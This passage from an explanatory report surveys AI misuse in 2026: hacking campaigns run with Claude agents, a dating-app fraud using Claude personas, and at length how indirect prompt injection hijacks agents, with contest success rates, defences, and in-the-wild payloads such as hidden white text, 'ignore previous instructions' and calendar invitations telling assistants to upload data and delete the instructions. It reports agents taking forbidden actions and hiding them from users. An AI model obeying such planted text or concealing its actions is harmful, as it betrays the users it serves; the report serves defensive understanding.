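The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

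The hackers' requests also changed. Phishing (tricking people into giving away access) fell by 8.6%, and developing malware and other attack tools fell by 12%. Account discovery, which usually means looking for valid accounts on a system the hacker has already entered, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as a shift from getting into systems towards working inside them.

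The shift in techniques is fairly small, and the most common techniques hardly changed during the year. Risk scores rose more, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For example, if Anthropic's investigators became better at documenting serious cases, more of those cases would have had enough detail to be included in the study. The score also counts potential damage, so a hacker who wrote dangerous malware and never used it could score highly. The figures are reasonable evidence that hackers asked Claude for more dangerous help, but much weaker evidence that they did more damage.

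The study also shows why attackers' methods are a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques in the catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry on from one stage of an attack to the next, and the catalogue has no entry for that. Skill also made little difference to how many techniques hackers used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

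### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of misuse, from hacking to weapons. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do than of what attackers usually do. These are the main hacking cases other than the theft of AI vendors' keys.

| Who | What the agents did | Known results |
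|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Searched for leaked keys, then found and copied data inside victims' systems | In one breach, data from about 200 customers of a single software provider |
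| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown flaws around the clock and scanned foreign governments' networks | About 50 organisations targeted, more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and checked other models' findings | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including 140,000 records with people's political opinions |

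CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* emphasises how small some of the attacking groups were. One activist built a search engine to find members of a targeted political movement in stolen data, a project that would once have needed a team of programmers. Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was behind it.

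The activist got into a third of the targets, while the 2025 spies got into a handful of about 30. Many of the activist's targets were political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which may have had weaker defences than the large companies and governments the spies went after, so the difference doesn't show that agents improved by that much.

The speed of the attacks is harder to dismiss. One ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for a security team that needs a day to respond to an alert.

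More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the damage also depends on whom the attacker targets and what there is to steal.

The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's strongest models. Across all seven areas, the only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains their own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic says safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. A case from its biology section suggests that safeguards can push people towards weaker models. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals did the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters on stronger models blocked such requests.

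Other explanations are possible. Mythos is not open to the general public, so few attackers could have tried it. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from the report. Safeguards may also send people to competitors. When Claude would have refused a request, one platform for life scientists automatically sent it to a model with looser rules. The record of misuse so far mostly concerns models weaker than the best ones available, so it probably understates what attackers could do with the best models.

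### Harm that needs no agent

Many kinds of misuse do not require a model to act. Anthropic uncovered one fraud in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude posed as most of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep talking. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

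The studio used Claude to build the apps, but the deception itself needed only a chatbot that could stay in character. The studio paid real people to do what Claude could not, such as video calls. Each conversation, viewed on its own, resembled ordinary role-play, so little in it would have prompted the model to refuse. The scheme resembles the sockpuppeting in the 2024 count, and its scale would once have required a large staff.

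Propaganda is also cheaper to produce, but it still needs an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Hardly any real people responded. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, those that reached the most people relied on state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic with links to Russia. Several others failed partly because Anthropic stopped them before they could build an audience. But Google reported in May 2026 that it had seen no breakthrough from AI in such campaigns.

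Making sexual images requires even less help from agents, because an image model can produce one from a single request. An agent would add little except perhaps help with collecting photographs or spreading the results. In the 2024 study, sexual images of real adults and of children accounted for 31 of the 249 counts. None of the seven areas in Anthropic's report covers sexual imagery, and the dating-app studio got its pictures from another company's model. Reports from companies that mainly provide text and coding models are therefore a poor guide to how common this abuse is, and they probably make AI misuse look more agentic than it is.

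Agents seem to matter more when the harm requires a lot of engineering. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In Mali, a customer, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Neither project involved hijacking anyone's agent.

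### More of the old pattern

So far, agents have mostly strengthened the pattern the 2024 study found, by letting people get more harmful work out of models for less money. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Cheaper labour makes more people and companies worth attacking, so attacks could become much more common even if the methods stay the same.

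This evidence is less useful for judging whether the other routes are growing faster. Anthropic finds attackers mainly by looking for customers who misuse Claude. Users have not broken any rules if their assistant obeys a malicious email or their agent deletes a database by mistake, so they would not normally appear among the 832 banned accounts. A study of banned accounts will therefore almost inevitably show capability exploitation, however common hijacking is.

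Attackers' agents may also add to the misuse that comes from hijacked and self-directed agents. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's report attacked AI companies' systems, and an agent that can repeat an attack on dozens of targets can also repeat a hijacking attempt. An agent that runs without supervision is also more likely to do something its operator did not want, as may have happened with the lost key in the JadePuffer attack.

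Capability exploitation could therefore become much more common and still make up a smaller share of AI misuse. If it doubled from 100 incidents to 200 while hijackings rose from two to 20, its share of the combined total would fall from 98% to 91%.

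## How an agent is hijacked, and how often tests succeed

To hijack an agent, an attacker usually needs only to put text where the agent will read it. In recent tests, this worked in from about 0.1% to more than 90% of attempts. Much of that variation comes from how hard the attackers tried, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

### Why an email can act as a command

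A model receives an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and the outside material the agent reads as a single stream of text. The software labels these parts, and developers train their models to give the developer and the user priority over text in a document. But the labels are part of the same stream, and the priority is only a tendency the model learned from examples.

NIST compared this flaw to SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. But a language model has no separate channel for text it should only read, because it reads documents and follows instructions by the same process.

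A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because someone who asks a coding agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide. The model has to judge which instructions the person or company it works for would want followed, and an attacker can try to fool it.

Suppose Rosa, who owns a bakery, has an assistant that can read her email and send replies. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages.

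1. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, Rosa's request and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a request to open the inbox, and the software opens it.
3. The software adds the new messages to the stream. One of them, apparently from a flour supplier, includes a line telling AI assistants to forward Rosa's lemon cake recipe to an outside address.
4. The model works out what to do next. If it treats the line as junk, it writes the summary. If it treats the line as part of the job, it asks the software to send the recipe.
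5. The software checks that the assistant may send email, which it may, and sends the recipe. It has no way to know whose idea this was.
6. The model gives Rosa her summary, which may not mention the recipe.

The recipe could be stolen only because the assistant could see private information, read text written by an outsider, and send data out. Each of these abilities is useful and fairly safe without the others, but an email assistant needs all three to do its job.

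Anthropic uses a broader definition, counting any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. This is sensible because some attacks don't need to send anything out, so blocking outgoing data wouldn't stop them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test in which a fake marketing email tries to get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

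### Two public competitions

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. In March and April 2025 Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-teaming contests, invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, which had $171,800 in prizes. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 invented settings. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

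Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and each failed at least once in every scenario.

Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

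Some of the direct attacks were also hijackings, such as one in which a user talks a medical assistant into revealing another patient's records.

Dziemian and colleagues describe another Gray Swan contest, which covered only indirect injection. In it, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They attacked three kinds of agent: those that call tools such as email or a shop's database, those that write code, and those that operate a computer through its screen.

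An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Software checked for the action, and another model usually graded the answer.

By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much worse when results are counted by scenario, because at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

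The rule about hiding the harm lowered these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those attempts also passed the check on its answer. The share was about a quarter for Opus 4.5. A user who notices a hijacking may be able to limit the damage, but can't undo the theft of a file.

The 27.1% from 2025 and the 3.2% from the later contest can't show whether agents became safer, because the two contests used different models, scenarios, denominators and definitions of success.

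Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how often this kind of attack succeeds, because participants had information that real attackers rarely get. They could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. In some ways, though, the contest was harder than a real attack, since participants could not write a second message after seeing how the agent responded to the first.

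More capable models were not reliably safer in either contest. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attack. How a developer trains its models seemed to matter more. This suggests that hijacking won't go away just because models get smarter, although within the Claude family the more capable models did resist better.

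### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, then it fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. Two developers with equally secure agents could therefore truthfully report 1% and 63%, if one reports the rate for a single attempt and the other the rate for a hundred.

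The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, and neither is true in practice. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives an attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios were presumably much harder than others, and in a few, every attempt failed.

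Putting an average success rate into the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed when targets vary. If half of all scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible, the average is 1%. For a hundred attempts, the formula then gives a 63% chance of success, but the attacker would succeed in about 43% of scenarios, and no number of attempts would get past 50%.

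Attempts also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker, because people learn from near misses and reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So an attack that took hundreds of attempts to find may then work about half the time.

This matters a great deal for email, because an attacker can search in private, on their own account with the same model, and send only the attack that worked. At 0.5% per attempt, the search would take 200 attempts on average, which software can easily run. The 0.5% measures how hard it is to find a working attack, and could badly understate how often an attack that has already been tested will succeed. Some attacks that worked in private would still fail, because each assistant has its own instructions, tools and filters, which the attacker can't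 copy exactly.

An attack that works on one model may also work on other companies' models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses therefore has reason to practise on the one that is hardest to beat.

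### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards have the most detailed injection results. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan built from contest attacks. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the attacker's chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

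These attacks are a fixed set, and the measured success rate depends on which attacks are included. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two results, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also began testing with its filters for dangerous requests switched on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

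An adaptive attacker, which changes its approach in response to the target's behavior, is a harder test. Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The September card reports results for the usual version of Shade and a new one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on. "Probes" are Anthropic's detectors, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

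| Model | Usual attacker | Usual attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when only the attacker changed. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a measure of real conditions, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers usually don't know their target so well, and repeated attempts may expose them.

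In the Fable tests, a safeguard against capability exploitation also probably made hijacking easier. A filter passes requests that look like dangerous hacking work from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that Opus 4.8 had answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, although the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

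Fable 5.1 did much better when operating a computer through its screen, where two of 2,800 hijacking attempts succeeded. Across 110 browser scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none did with Anthropic's strongest ones. But Anthropic had developed the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them, so the safeguards were tested only against attacks designed for another model. Attacks developed against the current product might succeed more often.

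OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on an earlier model also succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat. This fits the gap in the 2025 contest. These numbers don't support ranking GPT-6 Sol against Claude, because 2.9% could be an excellent result if the attacker was strong and adaptive, but a poor one if the test used a list of old attacks.

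Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates for attacks, according to VentureBeat, so the best evidence on Google's models comes from outsiders. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful contest attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better partly because some of the attacks came from contestants who had targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none had targeted Gemini 3 Pro. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Google has made progress against the attacks in older benchmarks, but its model can still be hijacked.

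### What each defence costs

Published defences often seem very effective until someone attacks them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

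For each defence, the team chose the method of attack that seemed most likely to beat it. Their automated attackers repeatedly wrote candidate attacks, scored how close each one came to succeeding, and altered the best ones. More than 500 people also took part in a contest against some of the defences. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. The team compared the two approaches on one set of scenarios. An automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

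The team wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how easily, and gave its attackers plenty of computing power. A 90% failure rate under these conditions means that a near-zero failure rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security, but it does not mean that nine in ten criminals would succeed.

The easiest defence is to word the agent's instructions more carefully. One method marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model keeps following it. Standard attacks succeeded against these methods as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Careful wording is worth using because it takes so little effort, but it doesn't justify giving an agent more access.

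Training the model to resist attacks is more expensive and can work better, but the results in published research are poor. Meta SecAlign, a model trained for this purpose, failed 2% of the time against standard attacks and 96% of the time against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues think this is because training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks and few others. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers got meaningful protection only when they kept generating new attacks during training. Still, the large differences between companies' models in the contests suggest that some developers' training does help. Developers can also make a model so distrustful of what it reads that it won't follow legitimate instructions, such as those in an installation guide.

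Filters are separate programs that look for injections before the model acts. Nasr and colleagues tested four, getting past three of them in more than 90% of attempts and the fourth in 71%. Anthropic's probes did better, cutting the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 by about four-fifths. One possible reason is that Nasr and colleagues let their attacker see the filter's score after each attempt, which Anthropic does not describe doing.

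The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate ones. Suppose Rosa gets 1,000 emails a month and one is an attack. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails will block about ten of them for every attack it catches, some of which could be cake orders.

Another defence runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside material probably caused it. This roughly doubles the computing needed, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded 76% of the time, or 95% when it knew how the defence worked.

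Restricting permissions doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If Rosa's assistant can write drafts but not send them, no email can make it send the recipe. She could also let it send mail freely to people she already writes to and require her approval for anyone new. Approving emails takes time and attention, and if she has to approve 60 a day, she will probably stop reading them. The approval screen should show her the actual recipient and attachment, not the agent's description of them, because a hijacked agent may describe them misleadingly.

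Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces some of these approvals with a second filter, which blocks actions that look dangerous. Because the probes check what comes in and this filter checks what the agent tries to do, an attack has to get past both. This is an improvement as long as the same trick doesn't fool both.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend going further and designing agents so that outside material cannot affect which actions they take. In Rosa's case, one model would see only her request and write a plan to open the inbox, summarise each message and show her the summaries. A second model, with no tools, would read and summarise the emails. Ordinary software would carry out the plan and refuse any action outside it. The supplier's email could still distort its own summary, but it could not add a step that sends the recipe.

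Agents built this way are less flexible. If Rosa asks her assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email requires, nobody can write the plan before reading the email. The design also doesn't stop outside material from being false. If she asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the plan will properly include a payment, but a forged invoice can still supply the wrong account number. The loss of flexibility is small and probably worth accepting for routine jobs such as summarising or sorting, but the choice is harder for the open-ended jobs that make agents attractive.

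### Whether anyone can solve it

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) attributes a similar view to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, at least for defences inside the model. This view is reasonable because, as long as a model reads instructions and data in one stream, its resistance depends on what it has learned, and testers can't try every possible text.

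Success rates have nevertheless fallen quickly on some tests. In February 2026, a single attempt to hijack Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen worked 17.8% of the time. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 in a similar test was 0.07%. Even if the two tests differed somewhat, attacks had become much harder.

Coding agents show the opposite trend. Also in February, Anthropic's attacker failed every time against Opus 4.6 in a coding test. Seven months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in most attempts. This is probably because the attackers improved, not because Opus 5 is worse than its predecessor. The earlier zero therefore probably reflected the attackers' limits as much as Opus 4.6's strength. Gray Swan built the stronger Shade for coding, so the good results for screen control may also look worse once a comparable attacker exists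 for it.

The pessimists are therefore probably right that no model will be immune, but agents may still be worth using if the losses are bearable. People still use bank cards for that reason, although banks have never eliminated card fraud. The risk from hijacking depends on how hard it is to find a successful attack and how much the attacker can gain from it. Better models and layered defences make attacks harder to find. Automated attackers make them easier to find, and hackers already have agents that can repeat a task for days. Giving agents more access to money and files increases what an attacker can gain.

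Hijackings can also rise while the success rate falls. If agents encounter a million malicious messages a month and obey 1% of them, attackers hijack 10,000 agents. If the rate drops to 0.1% but the number of messages grows to 20 million, they hijack 20,000. Red-teaming can estimate the success rate, but only evidence from real inboxes and websites can show how often attackers try.

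## Hijacking attempts outside the laboratory

People have put instructions for AI agents on thousands of web pages, but only a few hijackings have confirmed victims. Reports of "real-world" hijacking often don't clearly distinguish the two, so it helps to sort cases by how far each attack got.

In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack can work. In an attempt in the wild, somebody plants instructions where a stranger's agent might read them, whether or not any agent obeys. In a successful attack, an agent does what the attacker wanted. A measured loss is a successful attack for which somebody has also quantified what the victim lost.

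### Demonstrations on real products

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that a user starts with a click, but it did not check whether a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the assistant did this silently.

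In this attack, the assistant receives what looks like a request from its owner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Training the model to distrust web pages wouldn't help, but checking for a real click would. The attack is harder than sending an email because the attacker must first get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser.

Permissions were the bigger problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where companies run their own agents. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), Zenity Labs tricked one publicly accessible agent into revealing its temporary cloud credentials. Under the platform's default settings, those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations, take stored passwords and alter the agents' long-term memory to make a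 hijacking last. With tighter default permissions, the same trick would have compromised only one agent.

A third demonstration came closer to a real attack. Developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their apps through a public address. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet Security sent fake errors containing commands formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent read the advice and ran the commands.

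Tenet confirmed that the attack worked against more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster does not say whether that rate is a share of attempts or of targets. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations that attackers could reach in this way, but this figure measures exposure rather than actual attacks.

### Google's scan of the web

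Google searched the public web for hijacking attempts by people other than researchers and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a free archive of monthly web snapshots, each containing 2–3 billion pages.

Most pages containing a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" are articles about prompt injection, so Google narrowed the results in three stages. Software picked out pages with well-known phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to assess what the text was for and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the remaining pages.

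Much of the prompt injection found on websites was harmless. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that told visiting AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked assistants to include useful context in summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

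Google classed instructions as malicious if they tried to steal or destroy data. Some told an agent to collect passwords and email them to a given address, for example, and others told it to delete every file on its user's computer. Google thought those that tried to destroy data were unlikely to work, and most of them seemed to come from individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

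Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave the rise only as a percentage, without the number of cases. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300.

The scan also missed many places where an attacker might plant instructions. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login or block crawlers. It also contains no private emails, shared documents or calendar invitations, which an attacker can aim at a chosen victim. Searching for well-known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently, as a careful attacker's would be. Because the archive contains web pages but no record of agents' actions, Google could not tell whether any agent had followed the instructions it found.

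### Who writes the instructions

An academic study of the same archive gives the numbers that Google left out. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

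Those pages belonged to only 285 sites, so counting pages can be misleading. One template, an instruction for an agent to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on a single site. The sites' own operators had written 81% of the injections.

The researchers added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They then sorted the injections by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

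| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce junk, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 |
| Extract hidden information | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract information asked only for the agent's own instructions, which leaves four that sought other secrets.

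Khodayari and colleagues classify junk output as an offensive aim, but many of these site owners were probably trying to stop companies from copying their pages, like the artists in the 2024 study who used a tool to spoil models trained on their pictures. A data-collecting agent that prints random numbers instead of copying a page is technically hijacked, because it has been made to serve an outsider's aims, but treating that as the same kind of harm as a theft would be odd.

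The researchers also tested real injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for the crude injections in use in late 2025, and an attacker who tested an injection in advance could expect to do better.

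### What the security companies found

Two security companies drew more alarming conclusions that spring. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described hijacking through web pages as "being actively weaponized" and presented 13 cases.

The most convincing example was a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its makers had hidden 24 instructions telling an AI that reviews advertisements to approve the page. They used tiny text, several languages and a script that assembled an instruction only after the page had loaded. The scammers stood to make money if an automated reviewer let the advertisement through, so this was clearly more than a prank. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had got past an ad checker in actual use.

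The other 12 cases included a site that tried to get agents to buy running shoes, a spa that wanted only positive reviews, and a blog post that told AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Across everything Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

Unit 42 graded severity by the attacker's apparent intent, partly because it had little information about which methods worked. It therefore rated a hidden line telling agents to delete their database "critical", however unlikely any agent was to obey it. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it makes the listed attempts look more dangerous than they are.

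In April, Sewani reported similar findings for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Several of the ten payloads look like jokes or puzzles. One was an instruction for the AI to write a poem about corn. Another was a request for a secret API key, along with an instruction not to "spit out the flag". In hacking games, a "flag" is the hidden text that players look for, but Sewani classed the payload as attempted key theft.

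One site appears in both companies' lists. It contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Sewani took the exact amount and step-by-step directions as signs of a real attack. It may not have been one, because the account was called "shiftypumpkin", an odd name for a fraudster to choose.

Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and thought this pointed to organised tools. Copying is at least as likely, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, many of them defensive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

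Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell products that block these attacks, which gives them a reason to choose alarming words. Unit 42 recommended four of these products before describing its first case. Their evidence can still be sound, and both companies published the addresses of the sites so that others could check them. Google wants customers to trust its agents, yet it also expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

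In July, researchers at Zscaler, another security company, found sites that used hidden text to try to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun selling software that writes prompt injections. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes tools sold on underground forums from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions.

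The email tool hides text by making it white on a white background, so the recipient sees an ordinary message but an AI assistant may also read the hidden text. One PDF looked like a standard confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the instruction because of where the criminals had put it in the file.

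The calendar tool is more worrying because some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it. An assistant summarising the week could then read the malicious "agenda" without the victim opening anything. The sample invitation contained instructions for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete those instructions.

Proofpoint called these methods "still experimental" and named no victims. An advertisement shows only that a seller hopes to find buyers, and buyers on criminal forums can't easily check whether a product works. But the tool costs $150 a month, or $1,800 a year, so one modest theft could pay for it.

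Proofpoint suggested that criminals had been slow to attack AI systems because tricking people still worked well. Someone who already makes money from fake login pages has little reason to learn a less reliable method.

### Attacks on the parts around the model

Attackers can also corrupt the software that connects a model to other systems. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, often with broad access to files and commands. Users can add "skills", packages that teach it new tasks.

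In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported security risks in these add-ons. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers distributing packages disguised as useful skills, with hidden code to run unauthorised commands. These packages could search for private files, send them out or download more malware. OpenClaw later arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on its public marketplace, ClawHub.

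A malicious skill may not need to manipulate the model, because its code can run with the access the user has given the agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had distributed these skills but gave no number of victims, so the evidence supports only an attempted attack.

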